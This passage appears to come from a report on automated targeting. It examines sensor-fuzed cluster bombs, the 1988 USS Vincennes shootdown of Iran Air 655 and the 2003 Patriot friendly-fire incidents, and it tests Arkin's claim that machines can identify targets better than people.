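The last two rows follow from the weapon's purpose. The Air Force wanted each slug to stop a vehicle, but did not expect it to destroy one every time. A stopped tank keeps its height and stays hot for a while. Because each skeet detects targets independently, another may fire at the same tank while the crew is climbing out. International humanitarian law protects soldiers who have surrendered, but surrendering does not change the heat and height that the skeet detects.

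### What the tests measured

By early 1998 the Air Force had run more than 111 tests. It kept secret the most important result, the number of vehicles knocked out per pass. The Inspector General reported that 83% of the skeets functioned, above the required minimum of 79%. At that rate, an average of about seven of a bomb's 40 skeets would fail. This reliability figure does not measure how well the skeets selected targets.

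An earlier audit, in 1990, had found the planned tests inadequate and recommended that they include representative Soviet vehicles and heat signatures, and realistic terrain. The weapon passed its first operational tests in 1991, but in 1996 the test office judged it effective only when aircraft dropped it from low altitude, in level flight or a shallow dive, a limitation the tail kit was meant to address.

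The laser sensor also had problems, which were delaying the programme in 1998. *Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)*, the test office's report for 2004, says the improved version had met all its requirements by 2002 and that a later test had exceeded the required average number of kills, but it gives neither the required number nor the result. Textron, the manufacturer, told Flight International that in its first test the improved weapon scored four times as many hits as the old one and immobilised more than twice as many targets. This is the company's own account of a single test, though the Air Force also expected the changes to double the weapon's effectiveness.

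These figures all measure how many targets the weapon hits or how many skeets work. None of the reports includes how often a skeet fires at something harmless. Even a weapon that fired at every warm object of roughly the right size would do very well on a test range full of tanks.

### Iraq and Yemen

The bomb was first used in combat in Iraq in 2003. In April, as American and Kurdish forces advanced on Kirkuk, an American air controller named John Knight called for 16 CBU-105s against armoured vehicles, guns, trucks and troops along a four-kilometre ridge. Jenzen-Jones quotes him as saying that in five minutes they took out more vehicles than he could have with 16 ordinary bombs. Knight was there, but his account comes from Textron's publicity and includes no count of the vehicles hit. He also credited the weapon with a "zero dud rate", but Jenzen-Jones says the evidence from real use contradicts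 this.

Better figures exist for SADARM, a related American artillery shell with two submunitions that searched for vehicles using infrared and radar. The US Army stopped buying it in fiscal year 2000, largely because of its cost and poor reliability, but still had some in 2003. Two officers of the artillery unit that used it in Iraq reported that the unit fired 108 shells and knocked out 48 vehicles. Those shells held 216 submunitions, so if each vehicle took at least one, no more than 22% of them knocked out a vehicle of their own. The rest may have failed, missed, found nothing or hit a vehicle that another had already hit. Commanders still asked for SADARM instead of massed artillery fire against stationary vehicles, so it evidently compared well with their other options.

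The first field evidence gathered by people with no stake in the weapon's success came from Yemen. Saudi Arabia had bought 1,300 CBU-105s, and in 2015 the coalition it led began dropping them. Common Dreams' *Coalition Dropping US-Made Cluster Bombs on Yemen* (2015) reports that Human Rights Watch used satellite images to locate one attack on farmland within 600 metres of several dozen buildings. The World (2015) describes an attack after which a local hospital treated several injured people, but it does not establish whether a skeet had picked out a vehicle near them.

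The US government claimed that fewer than 1% of the weapon's submunitions failed to explode. Human Rights Watch (2016) found evidence of three attacks, in April and May 2015 and February 2016, that each left several canisters on the ground with skeets still attached. Two canisters with all their skeets would make eight failures, and to stay within 1%, the attack would have had to involve at least 800 skeets, or 20 bombs, with no other failures.

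The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. According to Jenzen-Jones, the American standard counts submunitions that fail "after arming". A skeet arms only once its canister has spun properly and released it, so skeets stuck in a canister may not count as failures. Bomb-disposal specialists whom Jenzen-Jones consulted consider these stuck skeets safer than most unexploded bomblets, but a farmer who finds one has no way of knowing that.

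These finds are of skeets that failed, and it is much less clear what the working ones fired at. Human Rights Watch reported that the February 2016 attack hit a cement factory's quarry. Quarries use trucks and diggers with hot engines, and if any were running that day, a skeet could have matched one to its target profile without any sensor fault. Any mistake would then have been in choosing to attack a quarry.

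### BONUS and SMArt 155

Two European artillery shells, the Swedish-French BONUS and the German SMArt 155, do a similar job with far fewer submunitions. Each shell releases two, which search the ground as they fall and, like the skeet, fire a slug from above.

BONUS combines infrared with a laser. According to Jenzen-Jones, its second model applies the two-sensor rule strictly, firing only if both the heat and the laser's three-dimensional outline match, so it does not fire at an object that is too tall, too flat or too wide. SMArt combines infrared with radar, which sends out pulses and also picks up the faint radio energy that objects give off naturally.

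BONUS drops on small wings at 45 metres a second and scans up to 32,000 square metres in under four seconds. SMArt descends more slowly under a parachute and searches about 35,000 square metres. A slower fall allows a simpler design, but it exposes the submunition to wind and gives the people below longer to react.

Neither shell had been used in combat when Jenzen-Jones wrote in October 2021. Ukraine has since fired both at Russian vehicles. Footage of successful strikes cannot establish their success rate, because it seldom shows shells that found no target.

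### The Convention on Cluster Munitions

Ordinary cluster bombs scatter bomblets that explode wherever they land, or fail to explode and can kill someone years later. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008 and in force since 2010, bans them for the states that have joined, which do not include the United States or Saudi Arabia. The treaty exempts weapons that meet five conditions, whose stated purpose is to avoid "indiscriminate area effects" and the danger from unexploded submunitions. Jenzen-Jones checked several weapons against these conditions.

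| Condition | CBU-97/CBU-105 | BONUS | SMArt 155 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | No (40) | Yes (2) | Yes (2) |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | No (3.4 kg) | Yes (6.5 kg) | Yes (6–7 kg) |
| Each designed to detect and engage a single target object | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic self-destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic self-deactivation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exempt from the ban? | No | Yes | Yes |

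The American bomb fails on number and weight alone. Textron does not regard the skeets as submunitions. This matters because the treaty defines a cluster munition by submunitions that weigh less than 20 kilograms each, and a loaded canister weighs 29. If only the canisters counted, the bomb would fall outside the definition. But the treaty defines an explosive submunition as a weapon that a larger weapon releases and that works by exploding. A skeet fits that definition, so Jenzen-Jones counts all 40.

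The limits on number and weight are hard to defend as safeguards in themselves. A battery can fire 20 BONUS shells at one field without breaching the treaty, putting 40 submunitions over it, as many as the banned bomb carries. The limits do make each attack more expensive, and they rule out a single bomb that scatters hundreds of tiny bomblets over a field. A critic quoted by Jenzen-Jones called them largely arbitrary, and Jenzen-Jones attributes most of the reduction in danger from duds to the electronics that destroy or disable them.

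The third condition bears on Arkin's argument because it shows that governments accepted a weapon's own sensing as part of what makes it permissible. Sensing alone is not enough, since the American bomb meets the condition and is still banned. The condition also sets no limit on mistakes and does not require the "target object" to be military, so a submunition designed to fire at any single warm truck could satisfy it.

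The sensors here only have to do better than a bomblet that explodes on whatever it hits. A skeet that destroys itself over an empty field easily meets that low standard. Arkin compares machines with people, but none of the five conditions requires anyone to test the submunition against a person looking at the same vehicle.

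## USS Vincennes, 1988: accurate radar data misread by a crew under attack

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to attack them while they were fighting Iranian gunboats. Arkin cites the incident as an example of people misreading their sensors under stress. It is better documented than most such examples because the ship's computers recorded second by second what the sensors detected, and investigators compared the recordings with what the crew said they had seen.

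Most of the evidence is in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation, and two of his superiors then added comments: General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. All three thought the captain had acted reasonably on what he knew, but they disagreed about how much his crew's errors had mattered.

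### USS Stark and the rules of engagement

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and both were attacking ships in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet attacked the American frigate USS Stark by mistake. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) recounts that an American radar aircraft had told the Stark about the jet. The frigate did not fire at it, and the jet's missiles killed 37 of the crew. In sensor terms, the Stark's error was a miss and the Vincennes's was a false alarm.

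The Navy's response made crews less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to mistake a harmless aircraft for an attacker. According to Crowe, the revised rules of engagement stressed that commanders did not have to wait to be shot at and had a clear duty to protect their ships. The rules still required a captain to identify an aircraft positively before attacking it, unless it committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. A captain who thought an aircraft was behaving like an attacker could therefore fire without knowing what it was.

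Other instructions also encouraged crews to treat aircraft as hostile. Crews had to label every aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", a rule that Crist said he would correct. A 1986 order warned that a suicide attacker would probably seem to operate normally until the moment of attack. If a crew took this warning seriously, an aircraft that behaved exactly like an airliner would do little to reassure them.

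The Vincennes had also received more specific warnings. Iran had moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas on 25 June, and intelligence reports predicted trouble around the 4 July weekend. An F-14 patrol had flown from Bandar Abbas every day since then, with a logged start time of 07:00 GMT on three of the last four days. The airliner took off at 06:47, so its timing was consistent with a fighter. But more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, and the ship had a copy of the airline schedule.

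### From take-off to missile launch

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that combines a powerful radar with computers that track many aircraft at once and control the ship's missiles. Its captain, Will Rogers, sat in the combat information centre, a dark room full of consoles, and gave most of his attention to the gunboats. He relied on an air-warfare officer beside him for information about aircraft. That officer relied on men at other consoles, including the identification supervisor, who worked the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, and the tactical information coordinator, who reported on tracks over an internal voice circuit.

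The cruiser opened fire on the gunboats at 06:43. Four minutes later Flight 655 took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that military aircraft also used. It flew almost straight towards the ship, a little over three miles from the centre of a 20-mile-wide airway. The table compares the computer's recordings with what the crew reported or later recalled. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Time (GMT) | Distance | Recorded by Aegis | Reported or recalled by the crew |
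|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 feet; civilian code | Unknown, assumed enemy |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet; civilian code only | Military code; possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 feet | Iranian F-14; one officer suggests an airliner |
| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 feet | Some recall that it began to descend |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 feet; 371 knots | Descending by the end of this minute |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 | More than 12,000 feet; 380 knots | Descending and speeding up; the captain turns the firing key |
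| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 feet; 383 knots | Missile hits the aircraft |

The room was in some disorder during these minutes. At 06:50 the forward gun jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring its other gun to bear, throwing books and loose equipment off the desks. So many people were using the internal circuit that messages were hard to get across. One operator pressed the button to request a missile guidance radar more than 20 times without success, because the officer who had to authorise it kept pressing the wrong buttons.

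At 06:51 the crew told headquarters that they would shoot at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Headquarters agreed but told them to warn the aircraft first. Around the same time, an officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard, but nobody else questioned the label. When the aircraft reached 20 miles, Rogers held his fire because his ship had detected none of the radar signals that might be expected from an F-14. He turned the firing key about two minutes later. By Fogarty's estimate, he had then known of a possible air threat for three minutes and 40 seconds.

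### How the crew got a military code

Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* describes Mode II as the IFF code that identifies military aircraft and Mode III as the one that identifies civilian traffic. However, military aircraft can also answer in Mode III, and Iranian ones often did. Flight 655 sent only the Mode III code 6760, from before take-off until the missiles hit it. Airbus told investigators that it had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment.

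Fogarty's reconstruction of the error is easiest to follow in order:

1. The identification supervisor selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas. This set his IFF equipment's range gate, the area from which it accepted replies, over the airport.
2. He left the track selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved towards the ship, but the gate stayed where it was unless he moved it by hand.
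3. A military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas probably answered the ship's query with Mode II code 1100. The weather had created a "duct", a layer of air near the sea that traps radio signals and carries them unusually far, so the reply could reach the ship.
4. The supervisor took the reply to be from the moving aircraft. Because the ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used code 1100, he announced a possible F-14.

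At around 300 knots, an aircraft covers about seven and a half miles in 90 seconds, so the supervisor was looking at one place and receiving a reply from another. The track was correct and the reply was genuine, but together they gave a false identification because they came from different objects. Similarly, the two alarms in the earlier sensor fusion example helped only if they came from the same object.

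The main Aegis computer also queried aircraft automatically, and it always assigned a reply to a particular track. It received only code 6760 from the airliner. The tactical information coordinator said he queried the aircraft again after the F-14 announcement and got only a Mode III reply. This should have raised doubts, but it did not rule out a fighter, because Iranian military aircraft used both modes. The two pieces of equipment disagreed, and the crew relied on the one that had picked up the military code once.

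The airline schedule might have corrected the error. The supervisor looked at his copy when the track appeared but did not find the flight. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history for the US Navy, attributes this partly to the darkness, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure.

Fogarty recommended that the Navy look for a way to make the gate follow the selected track automatically. The operator who failed to move it was under stress, but because the design required him to move it by hand, a calm operator could have made the same mistake.

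### Why the crew believed that the aircraft was descending

The captain received correct figures for the airliner's distance and altitude until it was about 15 miles away. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, the tactical information coordinator reported that the altitude was decreasing, although his console would have shown it increasing. Crist concluded that the coordinator could not have been reading from the display.

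Other men in the room had been reading out the aircraft's rising altitude. Recordings of the ship's radio warnings to the aircraft give its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. Two of these warnings addressed it as an Iranian fighter, so the crew evidently still misidentified the aircraft even when they had its altitude right.

The displays did not make it easy to notice whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Aegis's four large screens showed each contact's position, course, speed and label, but could not show its current altitude. That appeared as a number on a small read-out at each console, so an operator had to remember an earlier number to recognise a climb. Crowe recommended that the Navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. Crist still faulted the air-warfare officer for passing on a report that the aircraft was descending without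 checking the read-out directly in front of him, which would have contradicted it.

To explain the mismatch, the investigators called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed. Drawing on their advice, Fogarty wrote that stress, task fixation (concentrating on one task so hard that other information goes unnoticed) and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role". The report calls this distortion scenario fulfilment. On this account, the coordinator had decided that the aircraft was an attacking F-14 and unknowingly reported its steady climb as a descent, which fit that belief.

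Some of the coordinator's behaviour supports this. He said he had used every gap on the circuit to remind his superiors about the aircraft, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. Fogarty thought the coordinator had partly taken over from an inexperienced officer whom he considered weak. Three other men supported the coordinator's report, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached the conclusion independently. If they had only heard him shouting, their agreement added no independent evidence, like the second console in the fusion example, which only repeated the first.

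Scenario fulfilment is still an inference about one man's thinking. The internal circuit he used is not on the list of circuits the ship recorded, so his exact words are known only from testimony. Some of that testimony is plainly unreliable. An air controller remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles away, but according to the tapes, it passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, while falling into the sea.

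Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation for the reported descent. The coordinator may have called out only distances, which others took for altitudes, or he may have confused the two figures on his read-out. Crist says the reported descent was 1,000 feet per mile. A listener who heard "eleven, ten, nine" miles as thousands of feet would think the approaching aircraft was descending at exactly that rate. The match makes this explanation more plausible, but it does not account for another operator's memory of hearing that the aircraft had dropped 5,000 or 6,000 feet by 12 miles away.

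### The track number that changed

Another explanation is that the computers caused part of the confusion. American and allied ships shared radar tracks over a data link. The Vincennes first labeled the airliner track 4474, while the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, labeled it 4131. When the computers matched the two tracks to the same aircraft, the Vincennes adopted 4131. Three minutes later, a British warship reported a friendly military jet as track 4474. That jet was over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles from the Vincennes.

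Cox writes that Rogers then asked about 4474, the old number, and was told it was descending at 450 knots. The answer was correct for the American jet, which was descending to an aircraft carrier. Dotterway reached a similar conclusion after comparing the recorded data with the crew's recollections and interviewing Rogers. She thought the crew's failure to tell the two aircraft apart mattered more than stress, and blamed the lack of "negative feedback", meaning a check that would have caught and corrected the error.

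The best evidence that data about the wrong aircraft got into the crew's discussion is that the speeds they gave for the airliner were close to a second aircraft's. The airliner was flying at about 380 knots, but members of the crew remembered 445 or 450, and the ship's report to headquarters gave 445. The second aircraft's recorded speed was 448 knots. The timeline in Fogarty's report confirms that this aircraft had the number 4474 and that someone on the Vincennes selected it for five seconds at 06:52. The report rejects a mix-up over the data link because no two aircraft carried the number 4131 at the same time, but that does not settle whether there was a mix-up involving 4474.

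The change of track number probably helped convince some of the crew that the aircraft was fast and descending, but it does not easily explain why the coordinator kept saying so as the airliner came closer. The system dropped track 4474 about 40 seconds after someone selected it, before the coordinator's last reports of a descent. The tapes also can't show whether the captain asked for the wrong number, because they recorded the actions at most consoles but not at his display.

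If Cox is right, nobody misread the data at that moment. An operator accurately read out data in answer to a question about the wrong aircraft, because the network had reassigned the track number to a different aircraft within a few minutes. An automatic system would not need to request data by spoken track number, but it would still have to match the tracks from several ships correctly.

### What Aegis could identify

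The incident is usually taken to show that people misread accurate data from a machine. Fogarty comes close to this view in the U.S. Department of Defense report when he says that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. Crowe agreed that the system had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate, but added that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The crew had to do that, whereas the Patriot missile system's software later classified targets itself.

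The radar data was accurate but provided limited evidence of the aircraft's type. The ship's radar operators could not tell how big a contact was, so they could mistake a wide-bodied airliner for a fighter. The aircraft's true speed did not distinguish the two either, because an Airbus normally climbed at 350 to 370 knots and Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400. The best evidence of an airliner was its steady climb along an airway and its civilian code, but someone still had to decide how much weight to give them.

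Fear would not have affected a fully automatic Aegis system with the same data, but its response would have depended on its rules. If the programmers had copied the Navy's instructions, the system might have classified any aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy and fired on those that ignored several warnings and came within about ten miles. It would then have shot down Flight 655 despite reading the data correctly. A rule to spare any climbing aircraft that sent only a civilian code would have saved the airliner, but it would also have spared an attacker who imitated one. Programmers in 1988 would have remembered the Iraqi missile attack on the USS Stark the year before.

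Arkin's point about self-protection is also weaker here than for an expendable robot. An automatic Aegis would feel no fear, but it would still have to protect the ship's crew, and its designers would have to decide how much risk to the crew to accept to avoid killing strangers.

### Whether the errors decided the outcome

Crowe did not think the crew's mistakes were critical. Without the military code, he argued, the aircraft would still have been an unidentified contact that Rogers had to treat as hostile. Iranian fighters had sent no code when they threatened American ships that April. The report of a descent puzzled him most, but he thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. He gave more weight to facts the crew had got right. The ship was fighting Iranian boats, and an aircraft from an airfield that Iran's military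 used was flying straight at the ship and ignoring warnings.

Crist disagreed, at least about the descent, writing that the last report of it "may have been pivotal". Fogarty's report likewise calls altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft does not intend to attack. Rogers said altitude was only one piece of information among many, but his conduct supports Crist's view. He had permission to fire at 20 miles and held back because a piece of evidence was missing. He was apparently still weighing the evidence when the false report of a descent reached him.

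Crowe also considered the errors one at a time, which can understate their combined effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that Rogers initially put the chance that the aircraft was hostile at 50%. Suppose too that one attacker in four would send only a civilian code, and one in five would still be climbing at 12 miles, while airliners nearly always do both. The code alone would lower the chance of an attacker to 20%, the climb alone to about 17%, and the two together to about 5%.

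The 5% figure depends on the two signs being independent. An attacker posing as an airliner would imitate both, and the 1986 order had told crews to expect something like that. Accurate readings would have made less difference to a crew worried enough about a disguised attacker, which helps Crowe's case. It also makes the incident weaker evidence for Arkin, because a machine's better reading of the sensors would then have been less likely to save the airliner.

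The aircraft's silence, on which both Rogers and Crowe relied, was weak evidence. By Cox's count, the Americans sent seven warnings on a military distress frequency and three on the civilian one. A briefing for ships arriving in the Gulf said that neither Iranians nor commercial aircraft would answer on the military frequency, so silence there did little to distinguish them. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy talking to air traffic controllers to monitor the civilian frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. Pointing a missile-guidance radar at the aircraft was no better a test, because airliners normally have no equipment to detect it.

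### The gunboats and the frigate

Critics of the investigation have focused on how the cruiser came to be in a battle at all. According to a critique the U.S. Naval Institute published in 1993, the Vincennes entered Iranian waters at about 06:40, and Rogers received permission to fire on the gunboats at 06:41. The boats did not turn towards the cruiser until 06:42. The unclassified version of the investigation's report left out the ship's entry into Iranian waters, and the time of the turn became public only when Crowe mentioned it to Congress in 1992. Soon after the shootdown, Crowe had told a press conference that the ship was in international waters, which he later admitted was wrong.

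Some details of the fight are still disputed. The crew of the ship's helicopter had reported gunfire from one of the boats earlier that morning, but the pilot testified that he had flown closer to the boats than his orders allowed. The Naval Institute's article describes a video in which the Iranian fire falls hundreds of yards short of the cruiser, but Fogarty's report includes testimony from sailors who thought small-arms rounds had hit the bow.

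If the critics are right, Rogers did much to create the conditions in which his crew misread the aircraft. They believed they were under air and surface attack at the same time, partly because he had taken the ship after the boats. The crew of the Sides had earlier nicknamed the Vincennes "Robocruiser" because they thought Rogers was too aggressive. Software that identified aircraft better could have corrected the crew's mistake about the airliner, but it would not have affected where the captain took his ship.

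The closest comparison is with the Sides, whose captain, David Carlson, was watching the same track and had also heard that it was an F-14. He told the article's author that he judged it to be no threat because it was climbing, fairly slow and emitting no radar signals, and because no F-14 had ever attacked a ship. Some of his operators recognised the code as an airliner's at about the moment the Vincennes fired, but he learned this only after the missiles had brought the aircraft down. People using ordinary equipment could therefore reach a sound judgement without relying on an automatic identification. But Carlson's task was easier, since he was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

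Carlson did not tell Rogers what he thought. When he heard that the Vincennes would shoot, he went through the evidence again and wondered whether he had made a mistake. The cruiser had Aegis and an intelligence team, so he assumed Rogers knew something he didn't. He later accepted part of the responsibility, saying he should have pressed for another look at the identification.

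## Patriot, 2003: a machine's wrong identification accepted by its operators

The crew of the Vincennes had to work out for themselves what kind of aircraft was approaching. In the Patriot, an American ground-based air-defence missile system, a computer labels each track as an aircraft or as one of several kinds of missile. In the first two weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot units acting on false labels shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his jet.

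### Why air defence came first

Militaries automated air defence early because missiles can arrive faster than a person can approve shots at them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ship's radar detects a group of missiles 20 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, which gives the ship about 67 seconds. If an officer needs ten seconds to check each track and approve a shot, he can approve shots at six missiles, and a seventh will hit the ship. If the missiles fly three times as fast, he has time for only two. A computer can check all of them almost at once.

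The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships at close range, is a typical human-supervised defence. Once the crew has switched it to automatic, it finds, tracks and fires at objects that match its target profile, but the crew can order it to stop. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the American advocacy group ARI, lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among the systems that can, under defined conditions, select and attack targets without a human. At least 30 countries had or were developing human-supervised defences of this kind by 2015.

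### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only after an operator authorises the shot, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes how the automatic mode came about. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

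One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that they had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks so much automation made sense for Safeguard because commanders would tolerate very high risks in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more objects to confuse with a target. Its software was "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

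That changed once the Army upgraded Patriot to attack short-range ballistic missiles, which leave too little time for a person to take part in each step. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses involving friendly aircraft, the Army came away very confident in the system and then reduced its operators' training and experience. Hawley had warned in a 1992 paper that this kind of trust would lead to trouble. After the 2003 shootdowns, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

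### The RAF Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003 (GMT), a British Tornado with a crew of two was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars, coming straight at them. They queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe), got no response and launched a missile, which killed both men in the Tornado instantly.

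The computer had applied its rules correctly. It classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

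A working transponder would have prevented the mistake. The ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF, before the flight, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The crew had a procedure for returning with a broken IFF, but they could only have followed it if they had known theirs was broken.

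The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of identification that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry concluded that this made the accident more likely. But if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, the aircraft could not have answered a Mode 1 query either.

The lack of a reply to the crew's own IFF query was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the computer had already counted the lack of a reply as a sign of a missile. If the crew took it as confirmation of the computer's label, they were counting the same evidence twice.

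Another unit might have supplied independent evidence, but the battery was poorly connected to the others. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery contacted its battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. According to the inquiry, a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

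The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

### The F-16 that fired first

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. According to US Central Command's statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, the pilot fired a HARM, a missile that homes in on radar signals, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, says the battery was believed to be an enemy one.

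The pilot correctly believed that a radar had locked on to him, but he mistook the friendly radar for an enemy one, so the misidentification that led to an attack was his, not the computer's. The Board's published summary does not give the computer's label for the F-16 or the state of the aircraft's IFF. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that the battery had locked on in preparation for firing. If so, the pilot probably had only seconds to decide, and attacking the battery may have saved his life.

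The Patriot crew's role is uncertain. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), which gives no source, claims that they had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the system on automatic. But in an account reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with the battery, recalled that everyone mistook the HARM's explosion for a mortar attack. The story about mortars may have started with that mistake.

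Patriots locked on to other friendly aircraft too. The historian Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, reports that several crews had to manoeuvre hard and call radar aircraft to get a Patriot to break its lock. In his last email home, Nathan White, a 30-year-old Navy pilot, listed avoiding Patriots among the main concerns, according to UPI (2003).

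### The Navy F/A-18

White died on 2 April, when a Patriot missile hit his F/A-18 near Karbala. By then commanders had changed the procedure in response to the Tornado's loss. Batteries could stay in automatic mode, but they kept their launchers on standby, so that no missile could be launched until someone had checked again and brought a launcher to "ready".

Hawley's account of how this safeguard failed can be set out in order:

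1. The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to radar interference.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare to fire.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher that became ready fired. The director either did not know their mode or forgot it under pressure.
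4. The missile, a new type called the PAC-3, switched on its own seeker as it neared the place where its target should have been. There was no ballistic missile there, but the seeker found White's jet.

If this is right, a working transponder might not have saved White. The operators thought they were attacking a ballistic missile, which would not have answered an IFF query. Hawley doubts the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft. Headquarters and the batteries could communicate, but the order did not affect the machine in the way the man who gave it meant.

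The official summary placed more blame on the soldiers. It found that two batteries had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. If interference had affected both radars, the batteries' agreement was weak evidence that the jet was a missile. Riggs also said that operators saw false targets labelled as incoming ballistic missiles and wondered whether they were real.

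An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight and that both crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board drew three general lessons. Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The links meant to combine data from Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft were largely missing, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Army had designed Patriot's largely automatic procedures for heavy missile attacks, and they did not suit this war.

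Trusting the machine's label works best when real targets are common, as in a heavy attack. In 30 days of war in Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or roughly 4,500 friendly flights for each missile engaged.

Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,500 sorties, which would be an excellent error rate for most machines. They correctly engaged only nine missiles, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Lowering that share to 1% with the same nine missiles would have required an error rate about 22 times lower, or one mistake in about 450,000 sorties. A test using only missiles as targets would have revealed almost nothing about this problem.

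### The case for the operators

The operators had good reasons to fire quickly. If the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting to see whether the computer would reclassify it could have been fatal. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew that shot down the Tornado had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and that investigators found no negligence. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

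Patriot often faced real missiles and did well against them. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* adds that Patriot units did not fire at six other missiles because of where they were predicted to land.

Patriot's interception of nine Iraqi missiles was a substantial success, even though the missiles were slower than the Scuds of 1991 and did not break up in flight. Nobody can say how many people they would have killed. But Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information found in *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) that Patriot could not cope with Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. It therefore missed some real threats in the same weeks that it raised false alarms on friendly aircraft.

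Requiring more human approval also has risks. After White's death, the Air Force allowed Patriots to fire only with its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley says this was often impractical against a ballistic missile and effectively removed Patriot from the war. By luck, no more ballistic missiles came. He still thinks that crews need a high degree of automation when many missiles arrive together, and that operators who distrust the machine too much can also fail.

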